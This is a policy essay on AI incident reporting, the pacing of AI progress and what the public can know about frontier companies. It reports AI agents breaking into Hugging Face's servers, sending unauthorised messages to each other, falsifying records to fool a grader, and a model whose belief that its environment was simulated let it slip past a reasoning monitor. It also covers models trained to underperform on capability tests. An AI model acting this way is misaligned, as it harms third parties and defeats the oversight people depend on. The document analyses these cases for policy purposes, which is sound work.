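Product safeguards also do little about Benton's main worry, which is what happens inside the companies, where powerful models may run with fewer restrictions. AISI drew the same lesson from its own case. Internal monitoring can fail too. Anthropic tested a new system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and it missed the malicious package because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

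The incidents' implications for more capable models are less clear. In Anthropic's simulated version of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement if it carries over to the real world. But the newer models misbehaved only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows what they would do if the victims were real. A more capable model can also do more damage when it misbehaves. Even if the rate falls from 80% to 30%, the expected damage rises if the average harmful run does more than about 2.7 times as much harm.

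### What counts as a near miss?

Benton wants stricter rules for reporting both safety incidents and near misses, but defines neither. An *incident* can mean an event in which an AI system did harm, including by accessing someone's computers without permission, and a near miss can mean one in which it almost did. The OECD draws a similar line between AI incidents and AI hazards. In explaining how the OECD's monitor classified the Anthropic cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026) emphasises that a malfunction directly caused unauthorised access.

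Suppose an AI agent inside a company tries to copy a customer's private data, but a safeguard blocks it and nobody outside is affected. One could say that nothing happened because the safeguard worked, or that the company has learned that its agent will try to steal data.

A sensible rule would depend on what stopped the agent. If the company had built and tested the barrier for this purpose, and had others behind it, the company could count the event and report only the totals. If the barrier was the last one, or was something the company had not planned, the event is a near miss and deserves its own report. AISI's worst case deserves one because the maintainer who refused the code was a stranger who happened to be careful.

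Reporting the total number of incidents would be useful as well. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as training went on. If OpenAI had been required to report such counts regularly, it would have had to look at them before the attack.

The monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, and the people who responded understood roughly what the agents were doing but let the test continue. A reporting rule that covered only failed safeguards would miss this case, so the rule also has to cover agents that staff have caught out of bounds and not stopped.

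Companies mostly decide what to disclose. OpenAI's agents also took over a wiki, and OpenAI reportedly knew about it for months. If so, it alone decided when to tell anyone else. A legal duty to report the incident would have given OpenAI a deadline, counted from the day its staff found out.

What happened to Anthropic's victims also supports such a duty. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Those affected in January could not have heard from Anthropic before August, because it did not know either. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement, so that disclosure led to the discovery of four break-ins, which is the kind of result a reporting system should produce.

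### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
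- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less damage than that, so only deception could make it reportable. Some agents did falsify their records. But METR found that they were trying to fool an automated grader, not people, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving the developer. The law also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so that exclusion might not apply. OpenAI could have argued either way about whether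 it had to report the attack.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, and reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature's original 2025 version also covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this was evidence of a greater risk of serious harm. That describes the Hugging Face attack well. The version that will take effect closely follows California's definition, so the same doubts apply to it.

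The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The act's code of practice, which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have signed voluntarily, gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day rule fits the Hugging Face attack better than any provision of the American laws. OpenAI could object that the main model was never on the European market, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

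| Rule | Deadline | Does it cover the Hugging Face attack? | Latest date, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Arguable | 4 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Arguable, but not yet in force | 23 July |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | Probably | 25 July |

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, before any of these dates, so none of the rules would have made it do so sooner. A duty to report would have been far more useful in June. A 72-hour deadline for reporting what OpenAI's staff found on 27 June would have fallen on 30 June, eleven days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. But none of the three rules clearly covers what the staff knew then, or AISI's worst case, in which the attack failed. California's deception clause is the only part of its law that can apply before anyone gets hurt, and it is narrow.

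A duty to report would have helped mainly by forcing someone senior to look at the decision to continue and sign it. A report in June would not have prevented the attack by itself. OpenAI's own staff had the facts and thought they could safely continue, and an official reading the same facts might have agreed.

A report also might not have reached the public, which is what Benton cares about. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

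### How pilots report near misses

Airlines learned in 1974 that keeping a near miss private can be deadly. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

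The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in roughly 100,000 reports a year. Airlines must still report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board.

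This summer, AI companies were in much the same position as United. On 6 July OpenAI told the maker of its shared system about a flaw that agents had exploited, but other AI companies did not hear that agents were leaving each other messages and getting online. A confidential scheme would also let individual employees report, so the team that noticed the message board in May could have filed a report without persuading anyone above them that it mattered.

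Anonymity would be much harder, though. There are thousands of airline crews but only a handful of frontier AI companies, and anyone in the industry could tell which company had reported a thousand agents attacking a website. To explain what went wrong, an AI company may also have to reveal how it trains its models, whereas pilots at rival airlines lose nothing by sharing a lesson about a mountain.

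### Too many reports, lawsuits and help for attackers

A badly drafted rule could overwhelm regulators. When Anthropic searched its 481 million records, an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which ended with the same four incidents. If the law had required a report for everything suspicious, officials would have received millions of reports, nearly all worthless. That risk is a good reason to report routine events as totals, but a weak argument against reporting near misses, since companies have to do the sorting anyway if they want to know what their agents are doing. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a similar system in which companies log all cases of agents clearly violating their developers' intentions and investigate the worst in depth.

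Short deadlines also produce mistakes. Anthropic blamed its wrong verdict of 30 July partly on its wish to disclose quickly. If it had waited until it was sure, the victims would have gone another six weeks without knowing that someone had broken into their systems. The European code deals with this sensibly by asking for a brief first report, then updates and a final report.

Legal exposure is a more serious objection. A report is a written admission that a company's software broke into someone else's computers, and the victim could use it in a lawsuit. Companies that fear this may investigate less or write down less of what they find. METR faced a related problem at OpenAI. It acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its report's wording.

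A legal duty removes part of that pressure, because a company that has to report gains nothing by punishing candour. But it cannot make a company look for things it would prefer not to find. A bargain like aviation's would help. A company that promptly reported a near miss could escape a fine for it, and the regulator could keep the report out of court, but anyone who was harmed could still sue. Concealing an incident would have to hurt a company much more than reporting it, and California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for companies that take in billions every quarter.

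Reports could also teach criminals how to copy an attack. OpenAI expects that attackers may start using groups of cooperating agents, and its technical report explains in detail how its agents broke in. OpenAI chose to publish that detail, but a first report to a regulator could leave it out. The regulator needs to know what an agent did, what it reached and what stopped it, and can usually wait for the method until someone has fixed the flaw. Leaving out the method would also avoid creating a government file of unfixed flaws, which would be worth stealing.

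## Holding AI progress at today's pace

Incident reports would show people how AI agents misbehave, but they would not slow the companies that build those agents. None of Benton's four demands would do so directly. He treats speed as a separate question and writes that just keeping AI progress from speeding up further "could be a win". This would require technical mechanisms, which he expects engineers can build, as well as political will and legal protection, which he thinks are lacking.

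### How a hold differs from a pause, a ban and a slowdown

*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. Holding today's pace is a mild form of pacing in which models keep improving as quickly as they do now, but progress doesn't accelerate. A slowdown reduces the pace below today's, and a pause stops progress for a time. A ban prohibits some kind of system, such as superintelligence, however slowly a company approaches it.

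Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles at the end of each year, and count a year of progress at today's rate as one unit:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total after 3 years | Total after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Pace held | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pace halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| One-year pause, then no limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

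Over three years, AI would make seven years' worth of progress at today's rate if nothing limited it, and three years' worth if the pace were held. A one-year pause would also result in three years' worth, but companies would then enter the fourth year moving four times as fast as they would under a hold. This is one reason Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause, which risks stopping AI only to resume it later in a worse position.

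In this example, a hold makes no difference in the first year, and the length of the delay after that depends on how much more progress it would take to reach dangerous AI. Benton fears agents smarter than any human within the next couple of years. If companies would build them after two years of acceleration, the same progress would take three years at today's pace, so a hold would delay them by one year. If it would take three years of acceleration, the same progress would take seven years at today's pace, and a hold would delay them by four.

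The effect of a hold also depends on when it begins. METR estimated that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, so a hold that began now would keep the faster pace. In his September essay, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down rather than just hold its pace, though he expected that progress would "still seem fast".

### What to measure

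Limiting the pace of AI progress requires a way to measure it, and no good measure exists. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that an extra point on a benchmark, unlike an extra degree Celsius, does not always represent the same increase in what is being measured. If an index of AI ability rises by 10 points two years in a row, a regulator can't be sure that the pace held steady.

Computing power is the easiest thing to count. Companies could agree to use less of it for research and more for serving customers, an idea Leicht credits to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. But the same chips do both jobs, so a company could disguise research as serving customers. A limit on computing power also wouldn't stop methods from improving. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a company can do work that would have needed three times as much computing power the year before. Most of the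 Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A regulator who watched only for larger training runs would have missed them.

Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting unseen text, does reflect better methods. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies use pretraining loss, together with other measurements, to set common limits. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

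This is a ceiling with a safety condition, which is different from holding the pace. A hold based on loss would let OpenAI's loss keep falling at the recent rate that Cotra and Denain calculated with a colleague. At that rate, the company could within months reach the range where it expects further transformative abilities. By this measure, today's pace is fast enough to worry anyone who shares Benton's fears.

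Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures in Kaplan's article, which compare the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

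| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 on loss would have allowed OpenAI to build o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

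Companies could also manipulate their loss. The limit would rule out low losses, so a company would want its model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Loss depends on the probability the model assigned to each piece of the real text, so a model that gives Z zero probability has an infinite loss as soon as one appears, though it could still be excellent at everything else. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

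Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fix this fairly easily with a shared test text. They worry more about what they call an *overhang*, better methods that researchers have discovered but companies are not yet using. In the example above, if companies discovered seven units of progress in three years and used only three, they would have four in reserve. A company that broke the limit, or someone who stole the unused methods, could then advance suddenly.

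Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. A limit that creates an overhang is harmful only if the damage from the later surge outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and a first standard would give companies something to improve. However, they think reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter AI despite the limit.

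Benchmark indices measure the finished model, so they capture what loss misses. But many of the tests are becoming too easy for the models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Indices can also give different estimates of the pace. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 was 90% on its own index but 40% on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. A regulator would have to choose which measure to base a limit on. Once the limit was in force, a company would gain by training its models to do badly on the tests.

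Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The first relates most directly to recursive self-improvement, and a rise in it could give early warning before capabilities jump. But it measures a possible cause of faster progress rather than the pace itself. Google's progress, for example, has been steady even with AI writing most of its code. A company could also lower its reported share by having an employee approve each step an AI system had already decided on.

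Kaplan wants to combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others. Combining measures would make cheating harder, because if a company moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its loss would stay steady but its capability score would rise. But the measures will sometimes conflict, and someone outside the companies will have to decide which to rely on.

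### The technical machinery

No such outside judge exists yet. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't say in his proposal who would decide whether a company had kept to a limit. Today's checks are voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves, Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own three measures, and METR has reviewed internal data. There is no agreed test text or limit, and no inspector has a right to read a company's training code.

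Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes how little outside assessors could see when METR prepared a report on several companies in the spring. Each question had to have an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them, and for months only a tiny group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. An inspector who has to justify every question in advance is unlikely to discover a form of cheating nobody has thought of.

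Cotra was writing about *Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Researchers in both countries could see nearly all AI research and run their own experiments, but could not copy the models' weights. It would then be almost trivial for a company's rivals to check whether it was keeping to a limit. But the companies would lose their most valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead. Cotra expects governments to settle for a more limited arrangement that relies on outside auditors.

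Inspectors would also have to keep up with faster progress. Leicht worries about what could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. In the third year of the example, AI improves four times as fast as it does today, so each quarterly report would cover a year of progress at today's rate. Evaluators who work inside the companies could notice changes sooner.

Benton's optimism about the tools for holding this pace is mostly justified. A shared test text, access for auditors and an account of how companies use their chips need no scientific breakthrough. Reliably detecting abilities that a company has hidden would be much harder. For the other measures, inspectors mainly lack permission, which depends on politics.

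### Political will

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August, according to Willison (2026), 1,324 people had signed the letter, including Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

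The employees asked for a way to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to slow it. That made the letter easy to support, and OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz defends this caution in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that if nobody prepares, companies and governments will later either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

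In his September essay, Amodei no longer made slowing down conditional. He argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The economist Acemoglu (2026) notes in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all joined the calls for pacing, and he attributes their support to negative media attention.

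In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a law should require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would limit the pace of progress without requiring a measure of capability, though someone would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger". If a company would otherwise produce such a model every four months, a three-month wait would lengthen the cycle to seven months, reducing the number of generations from three a year to fewer than two. The effect would be smaller if staff used the older AI to keep working on the next model during the wait.

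Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were seeking rules that would serve themselves. The White House had preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and board oversight but relies on companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks credited Trump's leadership for companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

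Some politicians want to go further. One draft bill in Congress would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. In Britain, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government would use its G20 presidency next year to seek an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks, but it did not propose limiting the speed of AI progress.

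Benton predicted that people wouldn't be willing to hold back while they couldn't see the frontier of AI. Events since then partly support this. Support for pacing grew after incidents that everyone could see, but the only agreement between the companies and the White House is voluntary. Leicht expects politicians to act once the speed of progress alarms them, and thinks they will use blunt methods, such as shutting down a company or two, unless someone has worked out better ones.

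### Antitrust and the lawsuit of 18 September

In the meantime, companies could agree on limits, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal between rivals to restrict output much like a deal to fix prices, because customers end up paying more or getting less. If two AI companies agreed not to release stronger models before next summer, they would be keeping a better product from customers. Customers who can prove they lost money can sue for three times the amount.

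An agreement between AI companies to slow down may break antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. An American engineers' society once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society couldn't justify the rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

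A company can still slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. It can also ask the government to limit everyone. Kaplan says companies could adopt Pachocki's limits individually, which is legally safer than signing a contract. But if each company adopted a limit only after the others assured it they would do the same, a court might infer that they had made a deal.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case looks weak on those facts, because several executives can favour the same policy without having made a deal, and the law generally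 protects companies that lobby for regulation. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit is expensive, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from talking to one another.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. They may both be right, because whether companies need a waiver depends on the kind of work. OpenAI can warn its rivals that agents are leaving each other messages, since giving that warning doesn't involve agreeing to restrict anything, but a joint promise not to train a stronger model is much closer to what the law forbids.

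In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would tell companies which kinds of cooperation the government does not intend to prosecute, but it would not stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September. An exemption could stop such suits, but companies might use it to agree to do less on safety. The Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of something similar in 1969, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls.

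Benton is therefore right that companies need legal protection for a private agreement. They would not need it if Congress set the limit, because obeying a law is not making a deal with rivals.

### China, delayed benefits and the leaders' advantage

The most common objection to slowing down is that Chinese companies would not slow down. Suppose a Chinese developer is half a unit behind and keeps accelerating as in the example, while American companies hold their pace. After one year it is still half a unit behind, but it then moves twice as fast and catches up six months later. American companies could therefore hold their pace for about a year without losing any of their lead, but would fall behind after eighteen months.

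That is a good reason to use the first year to seek an agreement with China, which would need the kind of checks that Plan A describes. The example may also exaggerate how fast a follower can go. Some developers improve their models by training them on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called *distillation*, and they can't do this with a model that nobody has built. Willison reports that Amodei, who fears that authoritarian governments will build the strongest AI, wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Leicht thinks the American lead is now large enough that the objection "but China" will no longer stop politicians from acting alone.

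Open-weight models create a related problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and train the model further, and the developer can't recall them. Any limit would therefore have to apply before publication. But open-weight models also strengthen the case for pacing. Leicht points out that people who defend computer systems may still be recovering from a powerful new model when an open version of it comes out. If the frontier moved more slowly, they would have longer to prepare.

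A slower pace would also delay AI's benefits. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if AI would lead to a way to end it, each year's delay would mean about that many more deaths. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.0075 percentage points would save the same number of lives in expectation. People should therefore accept a year's delay if they think it would reduce the risk by much more than that, and reject it if they think it would not reduce the risk at all.

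A hold would delay AI's benefits less than a pause would, because medicine would keep gaining from AI at today's rate. New drugs also need clinical trials, which take years even when a very capable AI designed the drug, so a hold would delay some cures only slightly. If Leicht is right that rapid progress could provoke a crackdown, a hold might even bring some benefits sooner.

Finally, limits might protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf objects to letting Amodei influence the pace when Anthropic is beating OpenAI and preparing to tell investors about a $30 trillion market. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on a similar suspicion. Whether they are right depends on how the limit works. If each company had to hold its own pace, the followers could never catch up. A ceiling shared by every company would slow only those near it, so the followers could close the gap. Pachocki's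 common limits would work this way, as would a ceiling that rose at today's pace. The cost of audits and risk assessments, however, would be hardest for small companies to bear, so lawmakers who wanted to avoid helping the leaders could apply those rules only to developers near the frontier.

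## What the public can know about progress inside AI companies

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the developers near the frontier need to know where the frontier is. Benton argues that outsiders can't know. He writes that a company could go through an intelligence explosion or lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". Either event could certainly begin unseen, but it is less clear that it could stay unseen, and the answer is different for each.

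### Models in use and models on sale

A company can use a model as soon as it has trained it. Staff may use it to write code and run experiments for months before customers can buy it, and some models never go on sale. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

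Most outside testers reach a model the way customers do, by sending it tasks over the internet. The tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, for example, cover public models. If a company keeps a model to itself, the public won't see a benchmark score for it unless the company runs the test and publishes the result, even if the model does much of the company's research.

This gap matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for four months before selling it. If AI capability doubles every twelve months, the public model is a third of a doubling behind. If doublings shrink to two months, the shortest in the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, the same four months amount to two doublings. The internal model is then four times as capable as anything outsiders can test, even though the company has become no more secretive. Brinsa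 (2026) makes the same point about oversight in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, arguing that the time between generations of models could shrink while a company's lead over the people assessing it grows.

Companies can also run their models with much more computing power than customers can afford. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely puts the difference at 10,000 times.

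Outside checks before release close only part of the gap. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to test the model itself. But companies arrange these checks because they plan a release, so a model like Model 2 might never be checked. METR made this argument in a January 2025 post, listed among its *Updates*, on why testing before release is not enough to manage AI risk. Companies can also decline a check. According to Ruberry (2026), *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Anthropic did not submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing in September.

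A loss of control could be even harder to see, because the company might miss it too. OpenAI took about nine days to learn what its agents had done to Hugging Face. At Anthropic, the filters meant to stop a model from helping build biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months ending in April 2026. This was a failed safeguard rather than a loss of control, but Anthropic did not notice it for most of a year, and outsiders had no way to detect it.

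### What companies publish

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which describes the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. The cards sometimes contain evidence about the pace of research. Mowshowitz notes that the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports every few months, and the August report ran to 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he used to doubt the value of these reports but now thinks they are very useful, because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. He adds the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers can't check.

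The rest of what the public knows comes from occasional measurements: OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, Google's statement that its internal index had risen steadily, and Anthropic's snapshot of the share of its research done by AI. Each company chose what to measure and when to publish the results.

The material that METR saw at Anthropic is the best guide to what AI companies keep private. It included detailed metrics from each stage of training, the computing power used in each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the company's work, and forecasts for a future model. METR's assessment gave readers only part of this material.

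The evidence that companies publish may not support their conclusions. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected to the size and wording of the staff survey behind this argument, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the published evidence. It accepted the conclusion because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for some time, METR had tested the model, and nobody had reported that it could automate a key field of research. Nobody could offer that kind of reassurance about a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

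### One report in two versions

Anthropic's August risk report is the clearest example of how much of what a company knows can fail to reach the public. In the public version, published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

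METR also read a private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

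An attentive reader of the public version could have worked out the general trend. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) highlighted the statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, and that its best tests had become too easy for the models. Someone who knew the safety framework might also have guessed that Anthropic mentioned a factor of 2 because it was comparing itself with its own threshold.

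But readers could not have told how close Anthropic was to a twofold speed-up. A significant speed-up short of that could be 1.3 times or 1.97 times. If the factor grew by 5% a month, a company would take almost nine months to reach 2 from 1.3, but only about nine days from 1.97. Readers also could not have known that Anthropic privately considered it plausible that it had already passed 2, a possibility it ruled out in public.

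In Anthropic's partial defence, its central estimate was below 2, and it thought the true figure was probably lower still. No indicator of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, but that imprecision is a reason to publish the estimate with its range. Anthropic could have written "about 2, probably a little less, possibly more", which would have been just as short and would have warned people.

METR published the correction on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By then 113 days had passed. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for what used to be more than seven months of progress.

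### Would it stay hidden?

The public did find out, which counts against the word "ever" in Benton's claim, and METR's review was not the only source. In the same week, Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. These disclosures did not depend entirely on Anthropic's goodwill, because companies selling shares to the American public must describe material risks, a duty Anthropic would not have had if it had stayed private.

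People can also look for indirect signs, such as revenue. Todd calculated in the spring that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the rising rate may only reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total. If two companies with equal revenue grow 3.5-fold and tenfold, their total grows 6.75-fold. Once the faster one has four-fifths of the revenue, the total grows 8.7-fold, although neither company has sped up. Revenue also comes from models on sale, so it would be a poor guide to progress at a company that kept its best model for research.

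Employees are another source, and Coxon's post reached far more people than any risk report. But employees can usually describe only what they believe, because they can't publish the data behind it.

An intelligence explosion would be very hard to hide for years, because the company would have to keep its staff quiet, mislead its investors and avoid selling anything that revealed it. Hiding one for a few months looks easy, and that could be long enough to matter. If AI capability doubled every two months, a 113-day delay before release would mean the public saw AI about a quarter as capable as the company's newest.

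The word "ever" is easier to defend for a loss of control. If a company lost control of an AI system for a week, regained it and found no outside victims, it might never tell anyone, and existing laws might not require it to, even though the public could learn most from such cases. If a system got out of its developer's control and did great damage, people would notice, though perhaps too late.

### What disclosure would contain

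Benton does not say which measures of capability and self-improvement companies should disclose. METR's work at Anthropic and the companies' own publications suggest a reasonable set:

| Indicator | What outsiders would learn | Already published by |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores that include unreleased models | How fast the real frontier is moving | Anthropic, through METR; Google, the trend only |
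| The date most staff could first use each model | How far behind the public models are | Anthropic, for some models, through METR |
| Pretraining loss | Whether the basic models are improving faster | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| How much AI speeds up research, with a range | How strongly AI already contributes to its own improvement | Anthropic, in part |
| Share of research that AI does | How close the company is to full automation | Anthropic; Google, for code only |
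| Division of computing power | Whether the company is moving chips from customers to research | Anthropic, once |
| How well people oversee AI agents | Whether anyone still checks the work | Anthropic, once |
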